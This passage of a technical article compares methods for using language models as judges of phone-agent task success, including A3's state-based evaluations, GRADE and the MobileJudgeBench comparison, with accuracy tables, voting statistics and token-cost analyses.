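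LlamaTouch looks for its annotated states in order, so it could catch such a run, but it may also reject an agent that correctly fills in a form in an unexpected sequence. A3 doesn't make that mistake, because it only compares the set of found states with the list. In the July 2026 version of A3, Chai and colleagues describe their models as verifying tasks "progressively". If that means each state has to follow the one before it, the newer version could also catch such a run, but it may reject correct runs that reach the states in a different order.

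**Short windows separate screens that the judge needs to compare.** To find the cheapest of seven nights at the Hong Kong hotel, the agent looks up seven prices. If each lookup takes three frames, the first and last prices are 18 frames apart, so a window needs at least 19 frames to contain both. Placing 19 screenshots in a row under the 2048-pixel limit would shrink each to about 108 × 240 pixels, bringing back the compression that windows are meant to avoid.

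With a shorter window, the judge can confirm that the agent looked up each night, but not that it chose the cheapest. A3 nevertheless prompts the judge in every window to say whether the agent's answer is correct. If a window shows only Thursday's price, the judge can check the amount the agent reported for Thursday but has no other prices to compare it with. The judge could make the comparison if it wrote down each price and carried its notes from window to window, but A3 carries forward only the names of the states.

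### The cost of reading frames again

Overlapping windows also make the judge read most frames several times. A run of *n* frames, with windows of *w* frames and a step of *s*, requires

frame readings = *w* × (⌈(*n* − *w*)/*s*⌉ + 1)

where the part in the outer brackets is the number of calls. (If the last window runs past the end of the run, the true number is slightly lower.) For 20 frames, the formula gives these costs:

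| Method | Calls | Frame readings |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence state | 1 | 20 |
| Essential state, window 5, step 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Essential state, window 5, step 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Essential state, window 3, step 1 | 18 | 54 |
| Essential state, window 5, step 1 | 16 | 80 |
| Essential state, window 10, step 1 | 11 | 110 |

On long runs, the judge reads each frame about *w*/*s* times, so a window of five with a step of one requires about five times as many frame readings as a single pass. Stopping early avoids some of these readings on successful runs, but a failed run usually requires all of them because the missing state never appears.

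Frame readings are a good guide to how many tokens the UI trees use, since the judge receives the trees again in full with every window, but a poor guide for the images, which shrink when merged. By OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o, the last screenshot alone uses 1,445 tokens, while all 20 screenshots merged into one row use only 765, because the shrunken row is so thin. A window of five also uses 1,445 tokens, so 16 windows use 23,120, about 30 times as many as the row. The judge receives each screenshot at 346 × 768 pixels in the windows, compared with 102 × 228 in the row and 768 × 1707 when it receives only the final screenshot.

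## What the designers' own tests show

The designers of A3 and of three similar judges for phone agents tested their judges against human verdicts and reported accuracies between 87% and 96%. These figures don't give a fair ranking of the judges, because one team counted sub-goals while the others counted whole runs, each team chose its own tasks, and the share of failed runs differed between tests. None of the four tests compared final-state, sequence-state and essential-state evaluation on the same runs. Wang and colleagues later did so for two of the three methods.

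### Three judges and a vote

Chai and colleagues first had GPT-4o write the checkers. Coding experts found only 24% of the generated checkers fully correct. For a hotel search, GPT-4o might write a checker that looks for the exact text "113 results", although the number changes with the date.

Asking models for a verdict worked better. People reviewed the verdicts on 50 tasks and found GPT-4o right on 43 (86%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 41 (82%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 (80%). The best and worst judges differ by only three tasks, and GPT-4o's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The test shows that all three models are useful judges, but 50 tasks are too few to tell which is best.

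Chai and colleagues then let the three models vote, and estimated that the majority would be right more than 92% of the time. They call this estimate conservative. It matches what three independent judges would achieve:

- all three right: 0.86 × 0.82 × 0.80 = 56.4%
- only Gemini wrong: 0.86 × 0.82 × 0.20 = 14.1%
- only Claude wrong: 0.86 × 0.18 × 0.80 = 12.4%
- only GPT-4o wrong: 0.14 × 0.82 × 0.80 = 9.2%

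The total is 92.1%. Voting helps because two correct judges outvote one that is wrong, so the gain depends on how often two judges are wrong about the same run.

| How the three judges' errors overlap | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| No two judges are ever wrong about the same run | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 92% |
| One run in ten fools all three, and other errors are independent | 88% |
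| Gemini repeats all of Claude's errors, and Claude all of GPT-4o's | 82% |
| Every error is shared by exactly two judges | 74% |

The estimate is conservative only if the judges tend to avoid each other's mistakes. In the last two rows, voting does worse than GPT-4o alone.

Shared mistakes seem likely, because all three models receive the same screens and the same question. A test of human judges provides some evidence of this. Sui and colleagues asked five people without special training to judge 100 visually ambiguous runs from AndroidDaily. One matched the expert verdict on only 54% of the runs and another on only 49%. If their errors had been independent, these two would have agreed on about half the runs, but they agreed on 81%. Models' errors may overlap less on ordinary runs, but independence is a poor default assumption.

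An earlier draft of A3 had a similar problem. It used two judges, with accuracies of 84% and 80%, and said that when they agreed, the chance of a wrong verdict was around 3%. Multiplying the error rates, 0.16 × 0.20, gives 3.2%, but that is the chance that both judges are wrong on any given run. They would agree on only about 70% of runs, so the error rate among those runs is 4.5%, again assuming independence. People would have to settle the other 30%.

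### High agreement when most runs fail

In the main A3 experiment, the LLM verdicts agreed with the reference verdicts on about 93% of runs. This is weaker support for the voting estimate than it seems, because most of the runs were failures and a judge that always answered "failure" would also have scored well.

The results for GPT-4o as an agent show how little a high agreement rate can mean. The LLM evaluation judged 3.9% of its runs successful and had an agreement rate of 95.5%. On 201 tasks, that is about 8 "success" verdicts and 9 wrong verdicts. The two percentages don't reveal how many of the 9 were false positives, but they limit the possibilities:

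| False positives | False negatives | Real successes | Share of them the judge recognised | Accuracy of always answering "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 17 | 47% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 44% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 99.5% |

In every case, the judge recognised fewer than half of this agent's real successes. It was more accurate than labelling every run a failure only if at least six of its nine errors were false negatives. For an agent that succeeds on a fifth of its tasks, 93% agreement would be much better evidence.

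The 93% probably describes essential-state evaluation, because *UI-Genie* (2025), which tests its own phone agent on A3, says the LLM half of the A3 evaluation is based on essential states. But the 201-task version of A3 doesn't report accuracy separately for the three methods. Its advice to use sequence-state evaluation only for fewer than six states therefore comes from experience with the method, and no published measurement supports it. Supporting it would require reporting accuracy by number of screens.

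Chai and colleagues give no accuracy for any method in the abstract of the July 2026 version. In the accompanying checklist, they say they kept their code's default settings and collected the human data themselves.

### How good the model-written lists are

The A3 check of 30 model-written lists, which found no errors, is weak evidence of their quality. If one list in twenty were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 21% of the time.

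Sun, Hua and Xia (2025), in *AutoEval*, did a more detailed check of the same kind. For AutoEval, which calls its essential states sub-states, they wrote their own lists for 93 tasks from an existing benchmark, AndroidLab, and compared them with lists from GPT-4o:

- The model's lists covered 93.3% of the sub-states on the human lists.
- 10.5% of the model's sub-states were redundant.
- 9.8% were optional, meaning that an agent could complete the task without them. For example, an agent can open a YouTube video from the home page without searching for it.
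- 1.6% were invalid, often because they referred to a page that does not exist.

The two results may not conflict, since a reviewer who asks whether a list looks right will miss problems that comparing it with a second list reveals. AutoEval also uses a different prompt and asks for more detail about pages.

AutoEval counts a task as complete only when every sub-state has been achieved, so an invalid sub-state, such as a page that doesn't exist, makes success impossible. Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that invalid sub-states do no harm, because the judge will never mark them as achieved. Each list contains about five sub-states, so if the faulty ones were scattered at random, about 8% of lists would contain an invalid sub-state and 40% an optional one. An optional sub-state causes a false negative only when the agent takes a route that skips it.

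These figures give some support to ProBench's objection to model-written lists, though Yang and colleagues did not measure the problem. Newer models may write better lists than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek V3, the other model in the AutoEval test, had almost the same coverage and nearly twice as many redundant sub-states.

### Accuracy on sub-goals and accuracy on runs

In the AutoEval judge, one model describes each screenshot in words. A second model reads the description rather than the image and marks each sub-state as achieved or uncertain. It can also keep notes for later screens, which could help with the hotel-price task. Finally, a checking step rejects inconsistent replies, such as one that marks the text in a search box as achieved but not the page the box is on.

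Sun and colleagues tested this judge on 93 runs by people and 49 by an LLM agent, Mobile-Agent-E. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best of three reasoning models, it judged 94.3% of sub-states correctly in both sets. On the agent's runs, always answering "achieved" would have been right for roughly 79%, so the judge added information. Only about 2% of all its verdicts were false positives, but because only about a fifth of the sub-states had not been achieved, it wrongly credited roughly one in ten of those.

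The 94% accuracy is for sub-states, and accuracy for whole runs could be considerably lower. On the human runs, the judge missed 5.3% of sub-states, or about 25. If each miss fell in a different run, the judge would reject 25 of the 93 runs, even though people had completed the tasks. If the misses came in groups of five, it would reject only five runs. Some grouping is likely, because a missed page also rules out every element on it. Recall for whole runs could therefore be anywhere from about 73% to 95%.

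Some errors came from converting images to text. In one case, the description left out a visible "Sort" button, so the second model could not confirm that it was there. In another, the description was adequate, but the model failed to infer from the unselected descending option that a list was in ascending order. An average evaluation took eight rounds, about 55,000 tokens and two US cents.

### A log of actions beside the last screen

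ProBench adds its log of the agent's actions only when the last screen isn't enough to judge the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the judge and also wrote one of the two kinds of log. Yang and colleagues had people check its verdicts.

| What the judge receives | Tasks | Reported accuracy | Likely count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | The last screen is enough | 96.0% | 143 of 149 |
| Last screenshot and a log from the UI tree | The steps matter too | 89.7% | 61 of 68 |
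| Last screenshot and a log written by a model | The steps matter too | 94.1% | 64 of 68 |

Yang and colleagues give the percentages without a sample size. The last column is inferred from the number of tasks in each group, since one run per task would produce exactly these percentages. If this inference is right, the advantage of the model-written log comes from three runs, too few to establish that it is better. The main ProBench experiments used the log from the UI tree.

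The 96% is a good result for final-state evaluation, but the designers had selected tasks suited to it, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on tasks that hadn't been selected this way.

It is also unclear which runs people checked. ProBench automatically fails an agent that never signals completion, so those runs need no judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent, 117 of its 217 runs ended this way. The judge decided the other 100 and passed 87 of them. If the human check used these same 217 runs, the judge with the UI-tree log would have made 13 errors, all among the 100 runs it decided, for an accuracy of 87% on those runs. Always answering "success" on them might have done about as well.

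### The largest of the tests

AndroidDaily has its own judge, GRADE, and the most informative validation of the four. For each task, GRADE receives a guideline that states what the agent must do, how good its output must be, and what it must not do. A list of essential states leaves out the prohibitions. If the user asked only to preview an order, an agent that goes on to pay for it has failed, even though every required state appeared.

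GRADE goes through the run step by step and records evidence such as prices, selected items and obstacles, so details from intermediate screens are still available at the end. It then checks this evidence against the three parts of the guideline and combines the results into a verdict. An unresolved obstacle can lead to a verdict of "failure" even if the agent seems to have met the other requirements.

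Sui and colleagues compared GRADE with human labels on 879 runs, after three rounds of human review. GRADE matched the labels on 87.4% of runs, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They also published all four cells of the error table, so the other measures can be calculated. People labelled 213 runs as successes, so always answering "failure" would have been right on 75.8%. GRADE recognised 88% of the successes, and its kappa was 0.69.

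Its main weakness is that it accepts failed runs. It passed 86 of 666, and these made up 31% of its "success" verdicts. As a result, it would report a 31% success rate for the full set of runs, when the true rate was 24%. Without the second stage, which checks the evidence against the guideline, it would have passed 106 failed runs.

Changing the backbone made a much bigger difference:

| Backbone | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted |
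|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4% | 69% | 88% | 13% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 84.2% | 62% | 92% | 18% |
| Seed1.8 | 83.7% | 63% | 82% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.6% | 56% | 91% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 41% | 89% | 42% |
| Always "failure" | 75.8% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-4o, GRADE was less accurate than a program that marks every run as a failure. It recognised most successes, but it often accepted failed runs because it overlooked a wrong item or an unmet condition. GPT-4o's 86% in the A3 test came from different tasks and a different method, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the A3 result would not carry over to longer tasks in commercial apps.

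GRADE's error rate must also vary from agent to agent. On average, it accepted 13% of failed runs. If it had accepted that share of failures by MAI-UI-8B, the weakest of the twelve agents, it could not have given that agent a success rate as low as 9.7%. Stronger agents' failures are probably harder to spot, because they come closer to success. The two highest-scoring agents run on Gemini models, like the judge, and the published totals don't show whether GRADE is more lenient towards them.

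Sui and colleagues also tested whether written guidelines help in judging the 100 ambiguous runs. The five people matched the expert verdict on 49–60% of runs without guidelines. With guidelines, this rose to 56–67%, mainly because people accepted fewer failed runs. GRADE improved by only one run, from 72% to 73%.

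## An independent comparison on 931 phone runs

Wang and colleagues built MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 phone runs that people labelled as successes or failures, to compare final-state and essential-state evaluation on the same runs. They tested the two A3 methods and four other judges, each on five backbones. The A3 methods were about equally accurate, and on average both did worse than all four other judges.

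### The runs and their labels

The runs cover 289 tasks and 59 apps. The tasks come from six phone benchmarks: SPA-Bench (220 runs), AndroidWorld (205), A3 (154), AndroidArena (151), B-MoCA (123) and AndroidLab (78). Wang and colleagues brought all six into one test environment and had four agents attempt the tasks.

| Agent | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 259 | 203 (78%) |
| UI-TARS-72B | 235 | 124 (53%) |
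| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 83 (39%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 225 | 82 (36%) |
| All | 931 | 492 (53%) |

Successes and failures are almost equally common, so a program that always gave the same answer would be right on at most 53% of runs. Accuracy is therefore much more informative here than in the A3 experiments, where most runs failed.

Nine graduate students labelled the runs. Two to four of them independently reviewed each run, using a video, the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels, and they settled the rest by discussion. If one annotator in each disagreeing pair was right, a typical annotator was wrong in about half of the disagreements and would match the final label on about 94% of runs, which is a fairer human baseline for the judges than 88.4%.

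### What each judge received

| Judge | Screenshots | Other input |
|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | the last one | its UI tree |
| A3, essential state | a few at a time | a model-written list of states |
| SPA-Bench | all, with taps and scrolls marked | detailed rules for judging |
| AndroidArena | none, unless the text is missing | every action and the UI elements, as text |
| AgentRewardBench | the last one | its UI elements and a summary of the steps |
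| Simple baseline | up to 48, reduced in size | every action |

The SPA-Bench judge is a shortened version of the one Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2025) built in *SPA-BENCH* for the 300 single-app tasks in their phone benchmark. The original has two stages. Annotators first list pieces of text that must appear on the final screen of a successful run, such as "order" and "fries" for a task in the food-delivery app Deliveroo. A program reads the text on each screenshot, starting from the last, until it finds one that contains every piece. If none does, the run fails without any call to a model. Otherwise, GPT-4o receives the task and all the screenshots, with red dots where the agent tapped, and decides whether the run succeeded.

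In their own test against human labels, Chen and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.926 on English tasks and 0.884 on Chinese ones. Wang and colleagues dropped the text check and kept only the second stage, because the other five benchmarks have no such text annotations. Without the text check, F1 fell by 0.006 on English tasks and 0.113 on Chinese ones, so the omission probably matters little for English tasks.

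Chen and colleagues use a different judge for tasks that involve several apps, and it is closer to essential-state evaluation. One model divides the task into single-app subtasks, which a person reviews, and another model cuts the run into matching segments. The judge then checks the subtasks in order and can carry a detail, such as a company's name, from one app to the next. It had an F1 of 0.845. The version in MobileJudgeBench judges the whole run at once.

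Wang and colleagues wrote the simple baseline themselves. Its prompt describes each step in order and includes the screenshot as a separate image, with the long side reduced to 600 pixels. The baseline received every screenshot except in the 12 of 931 runs that had more than 48. For those, a program picked 48 at even intervals, always including the first and last. The baseline's instructions are to balance strictness and leniency, while the SPA-Bench judge's are to be "strict and cautious".

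### Accuracy

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels. The last row is the plain average over the five backbones.

| Backbone | A3, final state | A3, essential state | AndroidArena | SPA-Bench | AgentRewardBench | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.5 | 80.0 | 84.6 | 80.1 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4 | 78.1 | 88.2 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 90.8 |
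| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1 | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Average | 79.6 | 81.0 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 87.7 |

To estimate how much of each difference is chance, Wang and colleagues redrew the set of tasks at random 2,000 times and recalculated the results. They kept all the runs of a task together, since a task that is hard to judge in one run is often hard in the others. The baseline beat the final-state method by 4 to 14 points on all five backbones, more than chance would explain. Its lead over the essential-state method was also more than chance would explain on four backbones, but its 2.9-point lead on the fifth, GLM-4.6V, could be chance.

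The baseline's lead over the best of the other judges is much less certain. The baseline is statistically tied with SPA-Bench on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and with AgentRewardBench on the other three backbones. Wang and colleagues designed the baseline and tested it on their own dataset, which is another reason to give little weight to a one-point lead.

The weakness of the A3 methods extends beyond unfamiliar tasks. One of the two was the least accurate method in most combinations of benchmark and backbone. Even on the 154 runs of A3's own tasks, the most accurate judge was SPA-Bench with GPT-5-mini, at 88.3%. Accuracy carries over fairly well from one benchmark to another. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of the 30 judges on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, it scored an average of 2.2 points below the best judge there.

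Access to the whole run explains part of the baseline's advantage. This access need not be visual, since AndroidArena reached 88.2% with GPT-5-mini from text alone in most cases. But the judges also differ in other ways, including the wording of the prompt. Given only the last screenshot, the baseline still beat A3's final-state method by 7 points with GPT-5-mini, about half of its full 14-point lead. The A3 judges also ran with each provider's default level of randomness, while most of the others ran with randomness turned off. The results therefore compare complete judges and can't show how much each part of the design contributes.

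GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B served both as agents and as judges, so they might have favoured their own runs. Wang and colleagues found no such favouritism over all six methods combined. But the baseline with GPT-5-mini as judge accepted about 11 percentage points more of GPT-5-mini's own failed runs than the other backbones' verdicts would predict, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That is roughly six runs, far too few to explain this baseline's lead over the A3 methods.

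### Essential states against the last screen

Each cell below gives the figure for final-state evaluation first, then the figure for essential-state evaluation. The share of failed runs accepted is calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Backbone | Change in accuracy (points) | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −1.5 | 82% / 81% | 83% / 82% | 20% / 22% |
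| GPT-5-mini | +1.7 | 91% / 92% | 62% / 64% | 7% / 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.1 | 85% / 89% | 85% / 80% | 17% / 12% |
| GLM-4.6V | +3.8 | 86% / 85% | 71% / 80% | 14% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.9 | 88% / 83% | 69% / 81% | 11% / 19% |

Essential-state evaluation is 1.4 points more accurate on average, but the result depends on the backbone model. Wang and colleagues don't give a margin of error for this difference, but their margins for the baseline's leads over these two methods are about plus or minus three points. If the margin here is similar, the gain with GLM-4.6V is probably real, the gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is borderline, and the other differences could easily be chance.

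Checking essential states changes the type of error more than the total number of errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it raised recall by 13 points, but the judge also accepted almost twice as many failed runs. Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. For GLM-4.6V and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the extra evidence from earlier screens evidently outweighed the risk of missing a state on the list.

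The errors were most lopsided with GPT-5-mini. Its essential-state judge had a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 63.8%, which implies about 26 false positives and 178 false negatives. It would put the success rate across all runs at about 37%, when the true rate was 53%. The simple baseline with the same backbone made about 62 false positives and 24 false negatives.

These error rates also help to explain the 93% agreement that Chai and colleagues reported for A3. Suppose that only 10% of runs succeed, as was typical in their experiments, and that the GPT-5-mini judge still recognises 64% of successes and 94% of failures. Its accuracy would be

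0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.94 = 91%

A judge with 78% accuracy on a balanced set could therefore reach 91% on A3's mostly failed runs, but its precision would fall from 92% to about 54%.

The low false-positive rate of essential-state evaluation with GPT-5-mini is a weak reason to choose it, because WebJudge, the web judge that works from key points, also achieved a low rate with the same backbone and missed fewer successful runs. WebJudge had a precision of 92.2%, and its accuracy of 87.6% implies a recall of about 84%, 20 points higher than the essential-state judge's. Both methods begin by breaking the task into smaller requirements, so that step is unlikely to be the main cause of the essential-state judge's low recall. WebJudge makes its final decision from the relevant screenshots and the action history together, whereas A3 requires a separate match for every state.

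### Tokens and time

| | A3, final state | A3, essential state | SPA-Bench | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average tokens per run (thousands)** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.9 | 63.8 | 42.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6 | 18.8 | 21.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 4.2 | 38.6 | 42.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 3.6 |
| **Median time per run (seconds)** | | | | |
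| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.7 | 21.9 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.5 | 60.8 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 13.4 | 116.8 | 47.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.9 | 38.8 | 15.0 | 7.9 |

Essential-state evaluation used 7 to 16 times as many tokens as final-state evaluation and took 4 to 9 times as long. The token ratio was highest with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where essential-state evaluation was also slightly less accurate. The times are only rough, because they include waiting at the provider and the judges didn't all run under the same conditions.

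The baseline used about as many tokens as the final-state method on most backbones, even though it covered the whole run, because it shrinks its screenshots and leaves out the UI trees. Gemini 3 Flash is an exception because it converts images into tokens differently. With that model, the baseline used slightly more tokens than the essential-state judge but was still about three times as fast. WebJudge used by far the most tokens on GPT-5-mini, at 70,700 per run, because it scores every screenshot in a separate call.

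### Method or backbone

Wang and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in accuracy comes from the method and how much from the backbone. They started from the average of all 30 results, 84.1%. For example, A3's final-state method averages about 4.5 points below that, and GPT-5-mini averages 0.4 points above it. If the two effects simply added up, the combination would score 80.0%. It scored 76.4%, so the 3.6-point difference comes from this particular pairing. Squaring each kind of effect and adding up the squares over all 30 results gives its share of the total variation.

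| Judges included | Method | Backbone | Particular pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six methods | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Without the two A3 methods | 11% | 49% | 40% |

The shares reverse because the two A3 methods score far below the other four. With all six included, the methods' averages range from 79.6% to 87.7%. Without the A3 methods, the averages are within three points of one another, so the remaining results differ mostly because of the backbone. Wang and colleagues excluded the A3 methods because they had scored worst, which was bound to reduce the method's share, and they present the second calculation only as a check on the first.

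The choice of method still matters. With GPT-5-mini, switching from an A3 method to the baseline gained 13 to 14 points, more than any change of backbone gained within a single method. But if a judge already uses one of the four better methods, a better backbone is likely to help more than a more elaborate procedure.

The large share for particular pairings means there is no single ranking of backbones either. GPT-5-mini averages 77% with the two A3 methods, the lowest of the five backbones, but 88% with the other four methods, second only to Gemini 3 Flash. It scores highest with the three judges that cover the whole run in one input and lower with those that receive only the last screen or a few frames at a time. A plausible reason is that it tends to output "failure" when its input doesn't contain proof of success.

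### What the comparison leaves open

Wang and colleagues did not test sequence-state evaluation, the A3 method that merges all the screenshots into one image. SPA-Bench and the baseline come closest, but they send the screenshots separately, so a long run doesn't make each one smaller. If the originals measure 1080 × 2400 pixels, the baseline reduces them to 270 × 600. Merging seven in a row under a 2048-pixel limit would leave each one slightly larger, at about 292 × 650 pixels, but with eight or more each would be smaller than in the baseline. Models can evidently judge most runs from separate screenshots of about the baseline's size, but it is unknown whether they can still do so when the screenshots are merged.

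The essential-state results also depend on lists written by models, and human-written lists might have improved them. People can write such lists consistently. For *EVIDENT*, a benchmark of 220 web tasks (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently listed what an agent must check before it can give a reliable answer. A third annotator found the two lists equivalent for 48 of 50 tasks. Nobody has yet measured how much lists of this quality would help the A3 judge.

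The human labels in MobileJudgeBench record only whether a run succeeded, so they can't show whether an agent with an ESAR of 6/7 really got further than one with 3/7. This partial score is one of the main reasons to use essential states.

All five backbones date from 2025, and much stronger models are available as of December 2026. Better models should misread fewer screens, which could raise the accuracy of every method. They may help the essential-state method most, since it needs many correct readings in a row. But they can't recover evidence missing from the last screen, so final-state evaluation has less room to improve.

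No newer study appears to have repeated the comparison of the A3 methods on phone runs. The closest is a test in *EVIDENT*, where Nam and colleagues kept the web runs and the judge model the same and changed only the form of the input. They measured agreement with human judgments for runs of different lengths:

| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
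| Text describing the evidence on each screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All the screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Windows of eight screenshots | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Windows did worse than the full set of shrunken screenshots at every run length, including the longest, where windows should have the greatest advantage. This fits the phone results, but these windows were not part of A3's procedure. The judging was also harder, because the judge had to decide both whether the task looked complete and whether the agent had seen the evidence for its answer.

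Converting each screenshot to text before judging was far more accurate than either way of using the images directly. The model first extracts visible text and relevant visual details, and later steps match these records to the human-written list and to the agent's claims. Those steps cannot recover details that the extraction leaves out. In one run, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the extracted text omitted what the photograph showed, so the judge could not verify the claim.

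## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

The comparison of complete judges did not show which of their differences mattered, so Wang and colleagues also changed one input at a time in their simple baseline, using the same 931 phone runs. They did not test merged images, but other researchers have tested them with photographs, documents and video. An experiment on customer-support agents adds a way to tell whether a judge has detected a fault or just answers "failure" often.

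### How many frames, and how large

Increasing the number of frames from one to eight improves accuracy more than increasing it from eight to 48. With GPT-5-mini as the backbone and screenshots reduced to 600 pixels on the long side, the baseline was right on 83.8% of runs with only the last frame, 89.6% with up to eight frames and 90.8% with up to 48. About 62% of the runs have more than eight frames, so the eight-frame judge saw only part of them, but it made only about 11 more errors than the 48-frame judge. The list of actions that the baseline also receives probably makes up for some of the missing screens.

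The gain from showing the judge more than the last frame depends on its backbone model. Going from one frame to 48 added 7 points with GPT-5-mini, about 5.5 with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only about 2 with GLM-4.6V.

A second experiment kept the limit on total pixels constant, so showing the judge more frames meant making each one smaller. The sizes below assume original frames of 1080 × 2400 pixels. The three-frame results come from a separate test with the same pixel limit.

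| Frames, at most | Size of each | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1080 × 2400 | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| 12 | 540 × 1200 | 90.3% | 86.7% |
| 48 | 270 × 600 | 90.8% | 85.7% |
| 192 | 135 × 300 | 86.7% | 82.5% |

Three large frames leave out too much of the run, and 192 tiny ones are hard to read. Between 12 and 48 frames there is no clear winner, since each backbone did slightly better with a different setting.

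The drop in the last row is almost entirely due to smaller screenshots. Only 12 of the 931 runs have more than 48 frames, so raising the limit to 192 adds frames to those 12 and shrinks the screenshots in all the others. With GPT-5-mini, the judge gave about 38 fewer correct verdicts. It had judged 10 of the 12 long runs correctly with the 48-frame limit, so at least 28 of the lost verdicts must come from runs where it saw the same frames at a smaller size.

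This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a sequence-state judge would lose from shrinkage alone. When fifteen phone screenshots are merged into one row under a limit of 2048 pixels, each is about 137 pixels wide, almost the same as in the last row of the table. The judge would probably lose 3 or 4 points even if the model had no trouble with screens placed side by side. But GPT-5-mini was more accurate with tiny pictures of the whole run (86.7%) than with a larger picture of the last screen (83.8%).

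### UI trees, the agent's reasoning and the choice of frames

A3 supplies UI trees with all three of its methods. In the baseline, they made almost no difference by themselves. Wang and colleagues gave the judge three full-size screenshots and added the trees, the agent's written reasoning, or both:

| Added to the three screenshots | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.3% | 84.0% |
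| UI trees | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Agent's reasoning | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| Both | 90.1% | 84.3% |

The reasoning helped GPT-5-mini a little, and with the two together, its accuracy on three frames came close to its accuracy on 48. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained too little to justify the extra tokens. But these screenshots were full size, so the model could already read most of their text. A UI tree might be more useful alongside a merged image whose text is illegible, but nobody has tested this.

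The choice of frames also seems to matter little. The baseline picks frames at even intervals, so it could miss a confirmation message that appears for a single step. Wang and colleagues wrote an alternative sampler that favours frames where the agent typed text, switched apps, navigated or ended the run. With a limit of eight frames, the alternative scored 89.3% and even spacing scored 89.6%. The two samplers led to different verdicts on 57 runs, and even spacing was right on 30 of those. With a limit of 48, the samplers can differ only on the 12 longest runs, where the alternative got 11 right and even spacing got 10. Twelve runs are too few to show which sampler is better for long tasks.

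### The wording of the question

The last-frame version of the baseline receives the same final screen as A3's final-state judge, but with a different prompt and no UI tree. With GPT-5-mini, the last-frame baseline was 7.3 points more accurate (±3 points). Each cell below gives the figure for A3's final-state judge first, then the one for the last-frame baseline. The share of failed runs accepted is calculated from the published precision and recall.

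| Backbone | Accuracy | Recall | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4% / 83.8% | 62% / 82% | 7% / 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% / 85.5% | 85% / 88% | 17% / 17% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1% / 82.7% | 71% / 88% | 13% / 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% / 80.5% | 69% / 80% | 11% / 19% |

The gain with GLM-4.6V is also more than chance would explain, while the other two could be chance.

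Wang and colleagues ask their judge to be balanced, to assess the outcome rather than the path, and to count a success that came midway through the run. A3's prompt directs the model's attention to elements that conflict with the task. If the agent has created the subfolder and moved on, the last screen neither confirms nor rules out success. A model given A3's prompt will tend to answer "no" in that case, while Wang and colleagues' instructions allow it to infer that the task was done.

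The wording therefore changes how the judge treats missing evidence. With GPT-5-mini, the last-frame baseline recognised about 100 more successes than A3's judge but also accepted about 30 more failures, which makes it more accurate when 53% of runs succeed. If only 10% succeeded, as in many A3 experiments, and the error rates stayed the same, A3's judge would be right on about 90% of runs and the last-frame baseline on about 86%. The two would be equally accurate at a success rate of roughly 25%, and A3's stricter judge would be more accurate below that.

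Strict wording seems to do less harm when the judge is given the whole run, though the effect depends on the model too. The SPA-Bench judge also has strict instructions, but with GPT-5-mini and all the screenshots it recognised 95.5% of successes, slightly more than the full baseline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it recognised only 78.5%, against 86% for the baseline.

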